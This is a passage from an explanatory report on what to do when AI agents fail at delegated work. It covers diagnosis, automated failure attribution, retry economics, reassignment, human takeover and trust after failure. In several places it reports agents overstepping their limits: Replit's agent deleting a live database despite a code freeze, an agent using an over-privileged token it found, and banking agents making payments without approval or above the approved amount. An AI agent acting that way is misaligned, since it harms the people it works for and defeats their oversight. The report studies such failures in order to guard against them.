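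Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and introduced a mode in which the agent can plan but can't make changes. The separation works even if the agent ignores a code freeze.

### Diagnosing the cause

"It panicked" doesn't identify anything that Replit or Lemkin could fix. A useful diagnosis distinguishes between causes that need different remedies:

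| Cause | Example at the refund desk | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | The agent treats a delivery three months ago as "recent" | Give the number of days and run the claim again |
| Missing ability | The agent mistakes a shadow in a photograph for a dent | See whether it still fails with clear instructions and a complete file |
| Changed environment | The courier has moved the delivery date on its web page | Rerun old claims that the agent used to get right |
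| Missing authority | The agent can't open the courier's record, so it relies on the customer's word | Look for refused requests in the logs |
| Excessive authority | The agent changes a customer's bank details | Check whether the task required that permission |
| Delegator's own error | The supervisor sets the deadline for claims at 6 days instead of 60 | Compare the instruction with the refund policy |

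Reruns should use a test copy so that they don't send real payments. One success proves little, as in a trial before delegation, so the supervisor should repeat each test several times.

Several causes can combine to produce a failure. At PocketOS, the agent lacked a working credential for its task and then found a token with far too much authority. Vague instructions can also do more damage than expected. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of about 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more harm than no plan.

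The supervisor may be reluctant to find her own error, so somebody else should check the instructions and permissions. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 13 of the 95 faults arose when the goal, limits and permissions were being set. Another 24 arose during planning and 34 while agents carried out the work. Half of the faults arose in the first 18% of the run, often long before anything visibly went wrong. Someone who starts at the visible failure and reads back only a few steps may therefore miss the cause.

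In 72% of the failed runs, the records contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. At the refund desk, for example, the customer's name on the order might have differed from the name on the claim. Anyone diagnosing a failure should therefore find out why nobody used the evidence, as well as where the first error occurred.

### How well software finds the responsible agent and step

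Long logs take people a long time to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for a failure's cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the responsible agent and step in each run.

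Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o analyse the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading everything at once was best for finding the agent, and reading one step at a time was best for finding the step. On average, random guessing would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12% of the time, so the 14.2% accuracy for the step was barely better than guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost always got the step wrong.

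| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, on Zhang and colleagues' runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, on deliberately inserted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* why the third containment step should preserve more than the agents' messages. Their records of 220 failures also include each agent's instructions and other inputs, and the system's setup. Without these, accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 17%. Letting the diagnostic software rerun the system to test suspected causes raised accuracy only slightly.

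*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made more progress by tracing how later steps used the results of earlier ones. With the same newer model, the three methods from 2025 found the right step only 18% to 32% of the time, so the model was not enough by itself. Using the diagnoses from *DeFA* to revise an agent's written skills led to accuracy on later tasks that was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the usual revision procedure.

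The 80% is probably too optimistic for real failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted one controlled error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. Each failure therefore has a known cause, whereas real runs may contain several mistakes and no clear point where they went wrong. Even on these runs, Deng and colleagues identified the type of error only 41% of the time, and the delegator needs to know the type to choose a remedy.

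Other benchmarks can make a poor method look good. A rule that always blamed the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on data that Naagarajan and Streif examined. Most of those agents had given up, and the labels put such failures at or near the end by convention. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

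Experts also disagree about where a run went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. Some of this disagreement may reflect how strict each expert was, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. The paper recommends combining diagnoses from different companies' models, which matched the experts' rankings better than repeated answers from one model.

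The choice of definition can also change who gets the blame. Suppose the refund agent accepts a forged receipt and the reviewer misses the forgery. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the agent made the decisive error because its mistake was the first that mattered. Chen and colleagues' definition would put the blame on the reviewer, who was responsible for catching the mistake and could still have prevented the failure. The supervisor may need to correct both errors, but she shouldn't discipline the reviewer on the basis of a definition that a programmer chose for debugging.

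Automated attribution may be more useful for finding patterns over many failures. Zhang and colleagues' three methods all correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in one system, though they were wrong about many individual runs. But systematic errors don't cancel out over many runs. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of that system's 58 failed runs, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent wrote. In at least 21 of those runs, the experts' labels blamed a different agent. Those agents may have made serious mistakes too, but replacing them would not have stopped the shutdowns.

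## Retrying, reassigning or abandoning the task

After containing a failure and finding its likely cause, the supervisor still has an unfinished claim. She can let the agent try again unchanged, improve its instructions, give it a smaller task, give the claim to another agent or a person, or drop it. An agent that has failed at a claim once is likely to fail at it again, so retrying may not be the cheapest option, even though another attempt costs only 20 cents plus the usual 50-cent review.

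### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause of the failure | Response | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | Retry unchanged | The courier's site timed out, so the agent asks again a few seconds later |
| Unclear instruction, or the delegator's own error | Correct the instruction, then retry | The supervisor changes the deadline from 6 days to 60 |
| Task too large | Hand over a smaller task | The agent collects the records and a clerk decides |
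| Missing ability | Use another agent or a person | A clerk looks at the photograph |
| Missing authority | Ask someone who has it | A clerk approves a $45 refund |
| Excessive authority | Narrow the permission, then retry | The agent loses access to bank details |
| Changed environment | Repair the tool, and use a person meanwhile | Clerks look up deliveries until the courier connection works |
| Result no longer worth the cost | Drop the task | The supervisor cancels an optional report |

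Retrying a task unchanged makes sense only when the fault may have passed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested a simple retry rule with programming agents. When a tool call failed because of a connection or input/output error, the software repeated it at most twice, after waits of one and two seconds, and then let the agent decide what to do. The rule added only 421 steps across 1,120 runs, but it made no significant difference to how many tasks succeeded. In 101 runs where a fault occurred late and triggered these retries, no later operation in the agent's working environment succeeded. A short limit on retries therefore keeps wasted work low, whether the fault is temporary or permanent.

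A failed attempt can also make the next one more likely to fail, because it usually stays in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each action. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) analyses this mathematically by giving each step of a task one chance of error on the first attempt and a higher chance after a failure. If each step of a ten-step task has a 2% chance of error, an attempt succeeds 82% of the time. If the failed attempt raises the chance of error to 5% per step, the retry succeeds only 60% of the time. Clearing the context would restore the 82%. The analysis assumes that failed attempts raise the error rate, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

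Clearing everything would also remove useful information about what went wrong. One set-up in *AgentRewind* restarts the agent in a fresh environment but gives it a file of notes on earlier attempts. The notes contain the first requirement that each attempt failed, the feedback, and an instruction not to repeat fixes that left the problem in place.

Sometimes only part of a task needs to be redone. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four recent models 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. In half of the tasks, the agent received all its instructions at once. Agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts at these tasks, but in 173 of the 574 they did not complete the actions that the decision required. A delegator could then keep the decision and hand over only the missing payment, record or email, because starting again would risk losing an acceptable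 decision.

An agent that lacks authority should wait for somebody to grant it, but some agents do not. Rupawalla audited nine tasks that required approval before a financial action. In 41 of the 255 attempts that carried out the action, the agent acted without approval or used the wrong amount. One agent transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650, even though it had read that its revised request was still pending. Retrying such a task without a technical limit on payments could repeat the breach.

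The supervisor should drop a task when the cheapest remaining way to finish it would cost more than the result is worth. Money already spent doesn't count. For example, suppose she asks the agent to sort five years of old claims by courier, hoping to save $200 in a negotiation. If the agent fails and the cheapest alternative is $600 of a clerk's time, she should give up. She can't drop a customer's claim in the same way, because the firm owes the customer an answer. When she does drop a task, she still needs to cancel its scheduled jobs and tell anyone waiting for the result.

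### What a retry is worth at the refund desk

The agent's 90% success rate does not mean that a retry has a 90% chance of working. Suppose 90% of the desk's requests are ordinary, and the agent gets 98.5% of them right. The other 10% are unusual, such as a claim where a neighbour signed for the parcel and then moved away, and the agent gets only 13.5% of them right. The overall rate is still 90%. These figures also fit the agent's record by type of claim if about 3% of missing-parcel claims and 31% of damaged-goods claims are unusual.

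Out of 1,000 requests, the agent gets 100 wrong: about 13.5 ordinary ones and 86.5 unusual ones. If it tries all 100 again, it should get

13.5 × 0.985 + 86.5 × 0.135 ≈ 25

of them right, so a retry after one failure has about a 25% chance of success. The 75 requests that fail twice are almost all unusual, and the chance that a third attempt succeeds is about 14%.

Suppose first that the review catches every failure. A retry costs $0.70 including the review, and a clerk handles the request for $4.00 if the retry fails. The average cost is

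$0.70 + 0.75 × $4.00 = $3.70,

which is slightly less than the $4.00 it costs to go straight to a clerk. A second retry does not pay.

The desk's actual review misses 20% of failures, and each missed failure costs $50. The cost of the first retry then becomes

$0.70 + 0.75 × (0.80 × $4.00 + 0.20 × $50) ≈ $10.60.

| | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another attempt succeeds | 25% | 14% |
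| Cost of one more attempt, then a clerk (perfect review) | $3.70 | $4.15 |
| Cost of one more attempt, then a clerk (review misses 20%) | $10.60 | $12.09 |
| Cost of going straight to a clerk | $4.00 | $4.00 |

Each attempt could produce another error that the reviewer misses. Even one retry would save money only if the reviewer caught more than 99% of failures. Retrying would lose money even if clerks also found the unusual requests difficult. If they got 10% of the returned requests wrong, going straight to a clerk would cost $8, while retrying first would cost about $13.

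The worst policy would be to keep retrying until the reviewer accepts an answer. On an unusual request, each attempt has a 13.5% chance of being right. The reviewer catches 80% of wrong answers on each attempt, which leaves a 17.3% chance that the attempt is wrong and the reviewer misses it (0.865 × 0.20). The agent tries again whenever the reviewer catches a mistake, so the answer the reviewer finally accepts is wrong 56% of the time.

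*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same problem in programming. Models can keep writing solutions until one passes a set of tests, but if the tests sometimes accept bad code, more attempts can't remove the risk of accepting it. When the researchers counted the harm from wrongly accepted code, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A single attempt is best at the refund desk, where errors are expensive and the agent fails mostly on the same hard requests.

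Repeated attempts help more when someone can reliably recognise the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The model produced at least one right answer on 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts at each, and on 98.44% with 10,000. But when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by a model trained to score answers, the same increase in attempts raised accuracy only from 40.50% to 41.41% at best.

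A retry with a better instruction can succeed much more often than an unchanged one. Suppose a clerk spends 50 cents' worth of time finding out that the customer has moved and adding the new address to the request. The retry then saves money if its chance of success is above about 79%. That chance is realistic if the missing address caused the failure, but not if the agent generally struggles with conflicting delivery records.

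### What happens when current agents try again

Tests that give agents the same task several times show how likely a retry is to work. Rupawalla reports how often each model fully completes a task, and how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. If the first rate is *p* and the second is *p*₂, the chance of success on another attempt after one failure is

(*p* − *p*₂) / (1 − *p*).

For GPT-6.1 Sol on tasks with a single set of instructions, for example, *p* is 55% and *p*₂ is 44.14%, so the answer is about 24%. The same calculation for the other models and for tasks with further messages gives:

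| Model | Single instruction: all attempts | Single instruction: after a failure | Further messages: all attempts | Further messages: after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 23% | 36.5% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 16% | 44% | 26% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 27% | 36.5% | 32% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 24% | 42.5% | 11% |

In every case, an attempt after a failure was less likely to succeed than an average attempt. Each column covers only 25 tasks, so small differences between models mean little. The tasks are private, which makes it harder for the models' developers to train on them but also harder for outsiders to check the results.

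A larger test suggests that the value of a retry depends heavily on the model. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Each model tried every task 20 times.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 66.5% | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks it never completed | 106 | 147 | 31 |
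| Tasks it sometimes completed | 160 | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks it always completed | 241 | 231 | 68 |
| Share of its failures that were on tasks it never completed | 62% | 70% | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but a delegator should treat their failures differently. About 70% of Astra's failures were on tasks it never completed in 20 attempts, so retrying those tasks unchanged would usually be pointless. Most of Kimi-K3's failures were on tasks it sometimes completed, so a retry is more likely to help, provided somebody can tell a good result from a bad one.

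Programming agents are inconsistent too. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each programming task. The number of tasks an agent solved on all three attempts was typically a third to a half of the number it solved at least once.

These tests make retrying look easier than it is, because every attempt starts with fresh records. In real work, the delegator would first have to undo the failed attempt's changes. Of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, 43% left at least one unwanted change. In 81% of failures, the agent changed something and then finished normally, so a supervisor who retried only when the agent reported a problem would miss most failures.

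### Giving the task to a different agent

A different agent may succeed where the first one failed, but only if the two have different weaknesses. Suppose the refund desk can use a second agent that also costs 20 cents and is right 90% of the time. If its failures are unrelated to the first agent's, it will settle 90% of the failed requests, at an average cost of $2.02 each. If it tends to fail on the same unusual requests, it will settle only about 25%, and the average cost will be $10.60, as with a retry by the first agent.

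With the desk's imperfect review, the second agent is cheaper than a clerk only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the tasks the first agent failed. For two agents that each succeed 90% of the time, this means the correlation between their failures must be below about 0.17, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together.

AI models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer.

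Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures measure how much forecasts erred in the same direction, so they aren't directly comparable with the refund desk's 0.17, but they suggest that asking a second model adds less than asking a second person.

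Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, which is a problem for a delegator who wants an accurate replacement.

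These studies mostly tested answers to questions, but in Rupawalla's banking tasks, agents made the same mistakes as one another while carrying out work. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for returned card payments and collect the processing fees. All four models subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged them again, in 27 of 32 attempts altogether. In another task, the models failed in all 32 attempts to work out how much was available to pay suppliers. A delegator who switched between these models after each failure would have paid for more attempts at the supplier task without getting a correct one.

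Switching models would have worked on a third task, in which the agent had to divide $40,000 among business partners. Gemini and Grok divided the money wrongly in 15 of 16 attempts, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol divided it correctly in all 16. A model that ranks higher overall can also do worse on some kinds of task. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had a slightly higher overall success rate than GPT-5.4 but completed only 50% of travel and hotel tasks, compared with GPT-5.4's 68%.

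The supervisor should therefore test a possible replacement on requests that the first agent got wrong. A high score on the whole queue would come mostly from ordinary requests that either agent can handle. As in the earlier trial, 11 correct answers out of 11 would be reasonable evidence that the replacement's accuracy is above the 75% threshold.

### The response cycle

Tomašev and colleagues describe a cycle for changing a delegation that is under way. It begins when monitoring reveals a problem or a change in circumstances. The delegator may have changed or cancelled the task, an outside service may have gone down, or something more urgent may have arrived. The delegate may be slow, over budget or unresponsive, or its work may have failed a check.

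The delegator then diagnoses the cause, decides how quickly to act and chooses a response. She might change the agent's settings, reassign one part of the task, or divide the whole task differently and reassign several parts. She can also escalate the problem to the original delegator or to a person overseeing the work. After the change, she continues monitoring, and the cycle can begin again.

In this framework, reversibility has the most influence on the choice. A reversible failure may trigger automatic reassignment. If the work is both irreversible and highly critical, a failure should lead to immediate termination or escalation to a person. This leaves some cases undecided, such as an $18 payment to the wrong customer, which may be irreversible but isn't critical, or damage to the order database, which is critical but may be reversible.

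Being able to reverse errors isn't enough to make an automatic retry worthwhile. With the refund desk's imperfect review, a retry by the same agent saves money only if an undetected error costs less than about $3.50. Such an error now costs $50, so the firm would have to recover about 93% of that. Automatic reassignment works best when errors are cheap to reverse and easy to notice.

An AI agent that runs the cycle may also be bad at deciding when to change course. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes tasks on which an agent should divert the work instead of going ahead. Of the 13 agents, 11 had no such task on which they made every decision correctly in all three attempts. A fixed rule, such as sending every failed unusual claim to a clerk, may therefore be safer than letting the agent decide.

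### Reassigning work by auction

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could bid for work that needs reassigning. The idea goes back to the Contract Net Protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980. In the protocol, one agent announces a task, others submit bids based on their abilities, and the first agent chooses the most suitable bidder. If the winner fails, the first agent can announce the task again.

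Agents are often overconfident, so a delegator who chooses the most confident bidder may be choosing the most overconfident one. Checked records of similar work are a better basis for choosing.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent that defaults on a task should pay any increase in price when the delegator auctions the task again. If the first agent charged 20 cents and its replacement charges 50, the first agent's operator would owe 30 cents. This discourages bids that are too low, but it would not compensate the refund desk for a $50 mistake. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest naming a backup agent in the original agreement, so that payment and reassignment happen automatically if the first agent misses a deadline. This saves time in an emergency, but the backup is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason.

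Frequent reassignment can become a problem of its own. Two barely qualified agents may keep passing a task back and forth, or one failure may set off a chain of reassignments that uses up resources and overwhelms the other agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest three safeguards:

- A waiting period before agents can bid for the task again.
- Limits on how much each result changes an agent's reputation, so that one failure doesn't immediately reverse the ranking of two similar agents.
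- Higher fees for tasks that delegators reassign often.

The refund desk can use a simpler rule, under which no agent gets the same claim twice and a claim goes to a clerk after two agents have failed at it. The log should record every agent that has tried the claim. Otherwise, a new agent may send it back to an earlier one.

Switching agents partway through a long task wastes work unless the replacement can use what the first agent finished. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a standard format for saving partial results. The replacement should still check those results, since the error that caused the failure may be in them.

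### Handing the work back to a person

The $4.00 cost of a clerk applies if she starts with a clean claim and still knows how to settle it. A claim that an agent has half finished may take longer. The clerk has to find out whether the agent has paid the customer, what it told him, and which of its notes are true. If this adds $1.50 of her time, the cost rises to $5.50.

A good handover note can reduce the work of taking over a task. It should list the actions the agent has completed, the evidence for each, the step that failed and any promises made to the customer. Software can take much of this from the payment and email records.

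Loss of skill is harder to fix. Tomašev and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* for what they call the paradox of automation. When machines do the routine work, people step in only for unusual cases and serious failures, so they lose the practice that maintains their skills and their awareness of what is going on. They remain accountable for the outcome but become less able to handle the cases where they are most needed.

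New employees have a related problem, because people often learn a job by doing its simpler tasks. A trainee at the refund desk might once have handled hundreds of missing-parcel claims before judging a suspicious receipt. If the agent handles all the simple claims, the trainee has to start with the difficult ones, and the desk may eventually have nobody who can check the agent's decisions.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an AI agent could do more cheaply. Trainees would get tasks slightly beyond their current ability, with help from the AI that decreases as they improve. Experienced staff could be required to explain their decisions in writing or describe in advance how a decision might go wrong. Tomašev and colleagues do not test how much practice people need.

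The refund desk can at least work out what it costs to keep the clerks in practice. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests in a week and the reviewer sends 80 failures to the clerks. The supervisor also gives the clerks 50 requests chosen at random from the rest. Each of these costs $1.98 more than it would with the agent, or $99 in total. The extra work pays for itself if it prevents the clerks' error rate on the 80 returned requests from rising by about 2.5 percentage points. The supervisor also sees how well the clerks handle ordinary requests, so she may notice a loss of skill before it becomes serious.

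A firm that wants to hand work back to people also needs enough people to do it. If the agent fails and the desk has kept only enough clerks for 80 requests a week, they can't take on 1,000, and the supervisor may feel forced to keep using a bad agent. A backup plan should therefore specify how many requests people can take over, how soon they can start, and which requests can wait.

### Organisations that took work back

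Organisations also have to decide what to do when AI disappoints on a whole category of work. They can abandon the delegation, so that the AI system no longer does any of the work, or make a partial return, in which people take back some of the work and the system keeps the rest. News reports may call both a reversal, but the two have very different implications for whether the delegation was a mistake.

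In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It reversed the decision in August. The bank told Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and began reviewing its internal processes.

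HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that the bank confirmed employees could stay in their current roles, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. Because it could still offer those roles, the bank could undo the decision without recruiting and training 45 new people. A reversal a year later would probably have been slower and more expensive.

The bank admitted misjudging how many people it needed, but it did not admit a fault in the bot. The stronger criticism of the bot comes from the Finance Sector Union, which said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. ITPro reports that the bot did not reduce calls as the bank had predicted, and that the union took its complaint to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union was in dispute with the bank, so its account is not neutral, but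 employees who answer the phones are well placed to notice a rise in calls.

Commonwealth Bank corrected one staffing decision but kept its wider plans for AI and for reducing some kinds of work. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reports that the bot was still sorting incoming calls when the bank announced the reversal. The bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) describes how it was developing and deploying AI at the end of that year. In April 2026, Bloomberg (2026) reported another round of job cuts, following one that affected about 300 roles. The bank attributed its workforce changes to evolving roles and skills.

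The Swedish payments company Klarna seems to be another case of returning part of a task to people. Information Age reports that Klarna rehired some of the customer service staff it had replaced with AI chatbots. This does not show that Klarna abandoned the chatbots, which could still be answering most customers. It also doesn't show whether the chatbots gave wrong answers, couldn't handle difficult cases or simply annoyed customers who wanted to speak to a person.

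ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026) describes companies as pruning their AI projects rather than abandoning them. In the article, Anushree Verma, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, reports growing interest in expanding the use of AI agents but expects projects without tangible value to struggle. She attributes failed pilot projects to unclear business value, rising costs and inadequate risk controls. Her account is one analyst's view, and the article gives no count of the projects companies have cut.

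Returning only part of a task to people can also be the cheapest choice. The refund desk's costs are lowest when clerks take back the damaged-goods claims and the agent keeps the rest, but the supervisor can't find this option unless she has kept separate records for each type of claim. If she had just the overall 90% success rate, she would see only a choice between keeping the agent and getting rid of it.

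## How failure changes trust and willingness to delegate

Commonwealth Bank reconsidered its use of AI once, after a dispute, but the refund supervisor must decide after every failure whether to give the agent the next claim. Her decision depends on how much one failure should lower her estimate of the agent's ability. People often lower their estimate by the wrong amount, or lower it reasonably and still make a poor choice.

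### What one failure should do to an estimate

The simplest way to revise an estimate is to count. Suppose the supervisor's belief about the agent is worth 18 successes and 2 failures, meaning that she is as sure of it as if she had seen 20 checked claims and knew nothing else. She expects the agent to get 18/20 = 90% of claims right. If it gets the next claim wrong, her estimate becomes

18 / 21 ≈ 85.7%.

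If an agent has succeeded at 18 of 20 tasks (90%), one failure lowers its success rate to 18/21, or about 86%. It then needs nine successes in a row to return to 90% (27/30), because an agent with a 90% success rate should produce nine successes for every failure. For an agent with an expected rate of 99%, one failure would take 99 successes to offset.

The same failure can be a reason to stop delegating one task but not another. When an error costs $50, delegation with review saves money if the agent is right more than 75% of the time. After the failure, the agent's estimated accuracy is 85.7%, so a reviewed claim costs about $2.59, compared with $4.00 for a clerk to do it. It would take five failures in a row to push the estimate below 75%. When an error costs $500, the threshold is about 89%, so a single failure is enough to push the estimate below it. A reviewed claim then costs about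 $16.47, compared with $13.00 by hand. The supervisor can therefore take back the claims where an error costs $500 immediately and leave the others with the agent.

How far the estimate falls also depends on how much evidence she already had. If she had checked 1,000 claims and found 900 correct, one more failure would lower her estimate only to 89.9%. A supervisor in her first week with an agent should react more strongly to a failure than one who has used it for a year, even if both had expected 90% of its claims to be correct.

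Some failures should not count against the agent. If a supervisor types a deadline of 6 days instead of 60 and the agent wrongly refuses a claim as a result, the error came from her instructions. She therefore needs to know what caused a failure before she revises her estimate of the agent's reliability.

### When a larger drop is right

The counting rule assumes that the next claim resembles the earlier ones and that the same agent will handle it. If the vendor has just replaced the underlying model, the old claims are weaker evidence. Suppose the supervisor counts each of them as a tenth of a claim. She then has the equivalent of 1.8 successes and 0.2 failures. Her estimate is still 90%, but one new failure lowers it to 1.8/3 = 60%. The size of the discount is her judgement, and she could choose a smaller one for a minor update.

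A failure can also make the supervisor aware of a class of cases that she had not considered separately. Suppose the agent mishandles a claim in which a neighbour signed for the parcel, and she realises that only one of her 20 earlier claims was of this kind. She had assumed that the agent was right on 90% of such claims, but her evidence was worth only one claim. With the failure, she has evidence worth two claims, so her estimate for this kind should fall to 0.9/2 = 45%. Her estimate for ordinary claims should hardly change. If she averaged the failure into one overall figure, she would trust the agent too much on claims with a neighbour's signature and slightly too little on the rest.

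Breaches of authority need different treatment because their cost has little to do with the size of the claim. Delegation with review saves the desk $1.98 a claim. If the agent does $20,000 of damage by using a login that nobody issued to it, one such breach in every 10,000 claims would cancel the saving. To show that breaches are rarer than that, by the reasoning used for trials, the supervisor would need about 30,000 claims in a row without one, or 30 weeks of work at 1,000 claims a week. She would also need a reliable way of detecting breaches, because the agent can break a rule and still issue the right refund. After a breach, it makes more sense to withdraw the relevant authority at once than to let nine good refunds restore her confidence.

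### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

People tend to react more harshly to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this tendency, with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory used eight facts about each business student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well the student had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

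The researchers randomly assigned participants to make 15 practice forecasts and learn the right answers, see the model's forecasts and the right answers, do both, or do neither. Each participant then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. In later studies, participants ranked American states by number of departing air passengers, or chose between the model and another participant.

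The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about students and nearly twice as large in predictions about air passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Watching a person make larger errors did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the person.

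The 741 people who saw both the human and the model forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model do better, this reluctance remained statistically significant in three of the four studies.

The participants were not wrong to lose confidence in the model. In the first study, people who had seen neither forecaster were far too optimistic about both:

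| Forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither perform | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who had seen both perform | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate, worked out from the bonuses each would have earned | 18% | 14% |

Experience made people less confident in the model but more accurate about both its performance and their own. Their estimate for the model moved about twice as much as their estimate for themselves, and they still rated the model slightly higher. But across the studies, most of those who had seen the model perform bet on the human, who was the worse forecaster, and so did most people who were equally confident in the two.

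A wish for perfection doesn't fully explain this choice. In Dietvorst and colleagues' largest study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state's rank exactly right. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants may have forgiven people more readily than the model because they expected people to improve. They rated people as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. Forgiving someone who will learn is often sensible, but nobody in this experiment received feedback during the paid forecasts, so there was little opportunity to learn. At the refund desk, a clerk who misreads a policy can learn from the correction, while the agent may repeat the mistake until someone changes its instructions or model.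 The supervisor should therefore ask whether anything has changed since the failure, whether the clerk or the agent was responsible.

### Letting people adjust the result

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can correct it when they think it is wrong. In a four-study manuscript of the paper, the researchers asked people to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Participants learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and chose between using it and relying on themselves.

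| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| First experiment (288 people): change nothing | 32% |
| Change any 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Later experiment (816 people): change nothing | 47% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| By up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| By up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

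A tiny amount of control worked about as well as a larger amount. Participants didn't use all the control they had. In the later experiment, those allowed to adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by an average of 5.

Another experiment, with 818 people, is closer to delegation after a failure because participants chose a method only after using one and learning how large its errors were. In the first round, the researchers decided at random who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged and who could adjust them. Only those who had to accept the forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning the results. In the next round, 12% of them chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust them.

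Control may be only part of the reason. People who couldn't change the model's forecasts only looked at them, so they had less chance to discover how hard the task was. Those who adjusted the forecasts had to think about each student, which may have made them more tolerant of errors.

Adjustments can make forecasts worse, but a tight limit keeps the harm small. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the forecasts unchanged (18.2). People who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5. Participants chose their own methods, so some of this difference may reflect differences between the people who chose each method.

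The refund desk could apply this idea when the agent proposes an amount. For example, a clerk might be free to change a $12 goodwill payment by up to $2. The idea is harder to apply to a decision with only two outcomes, such as whether to delete a customer's record, because the clerk can't make a small change. Letting her veto the deletion would give her much more control than participants had over the forecasts.

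### People who prefer the algorithm

Before they have seen any mistakes, people often prefer advice from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants identical advice and changed only its label, so that it appeared to come either from an algorithm or from other people. They measured how far people moved towards it:

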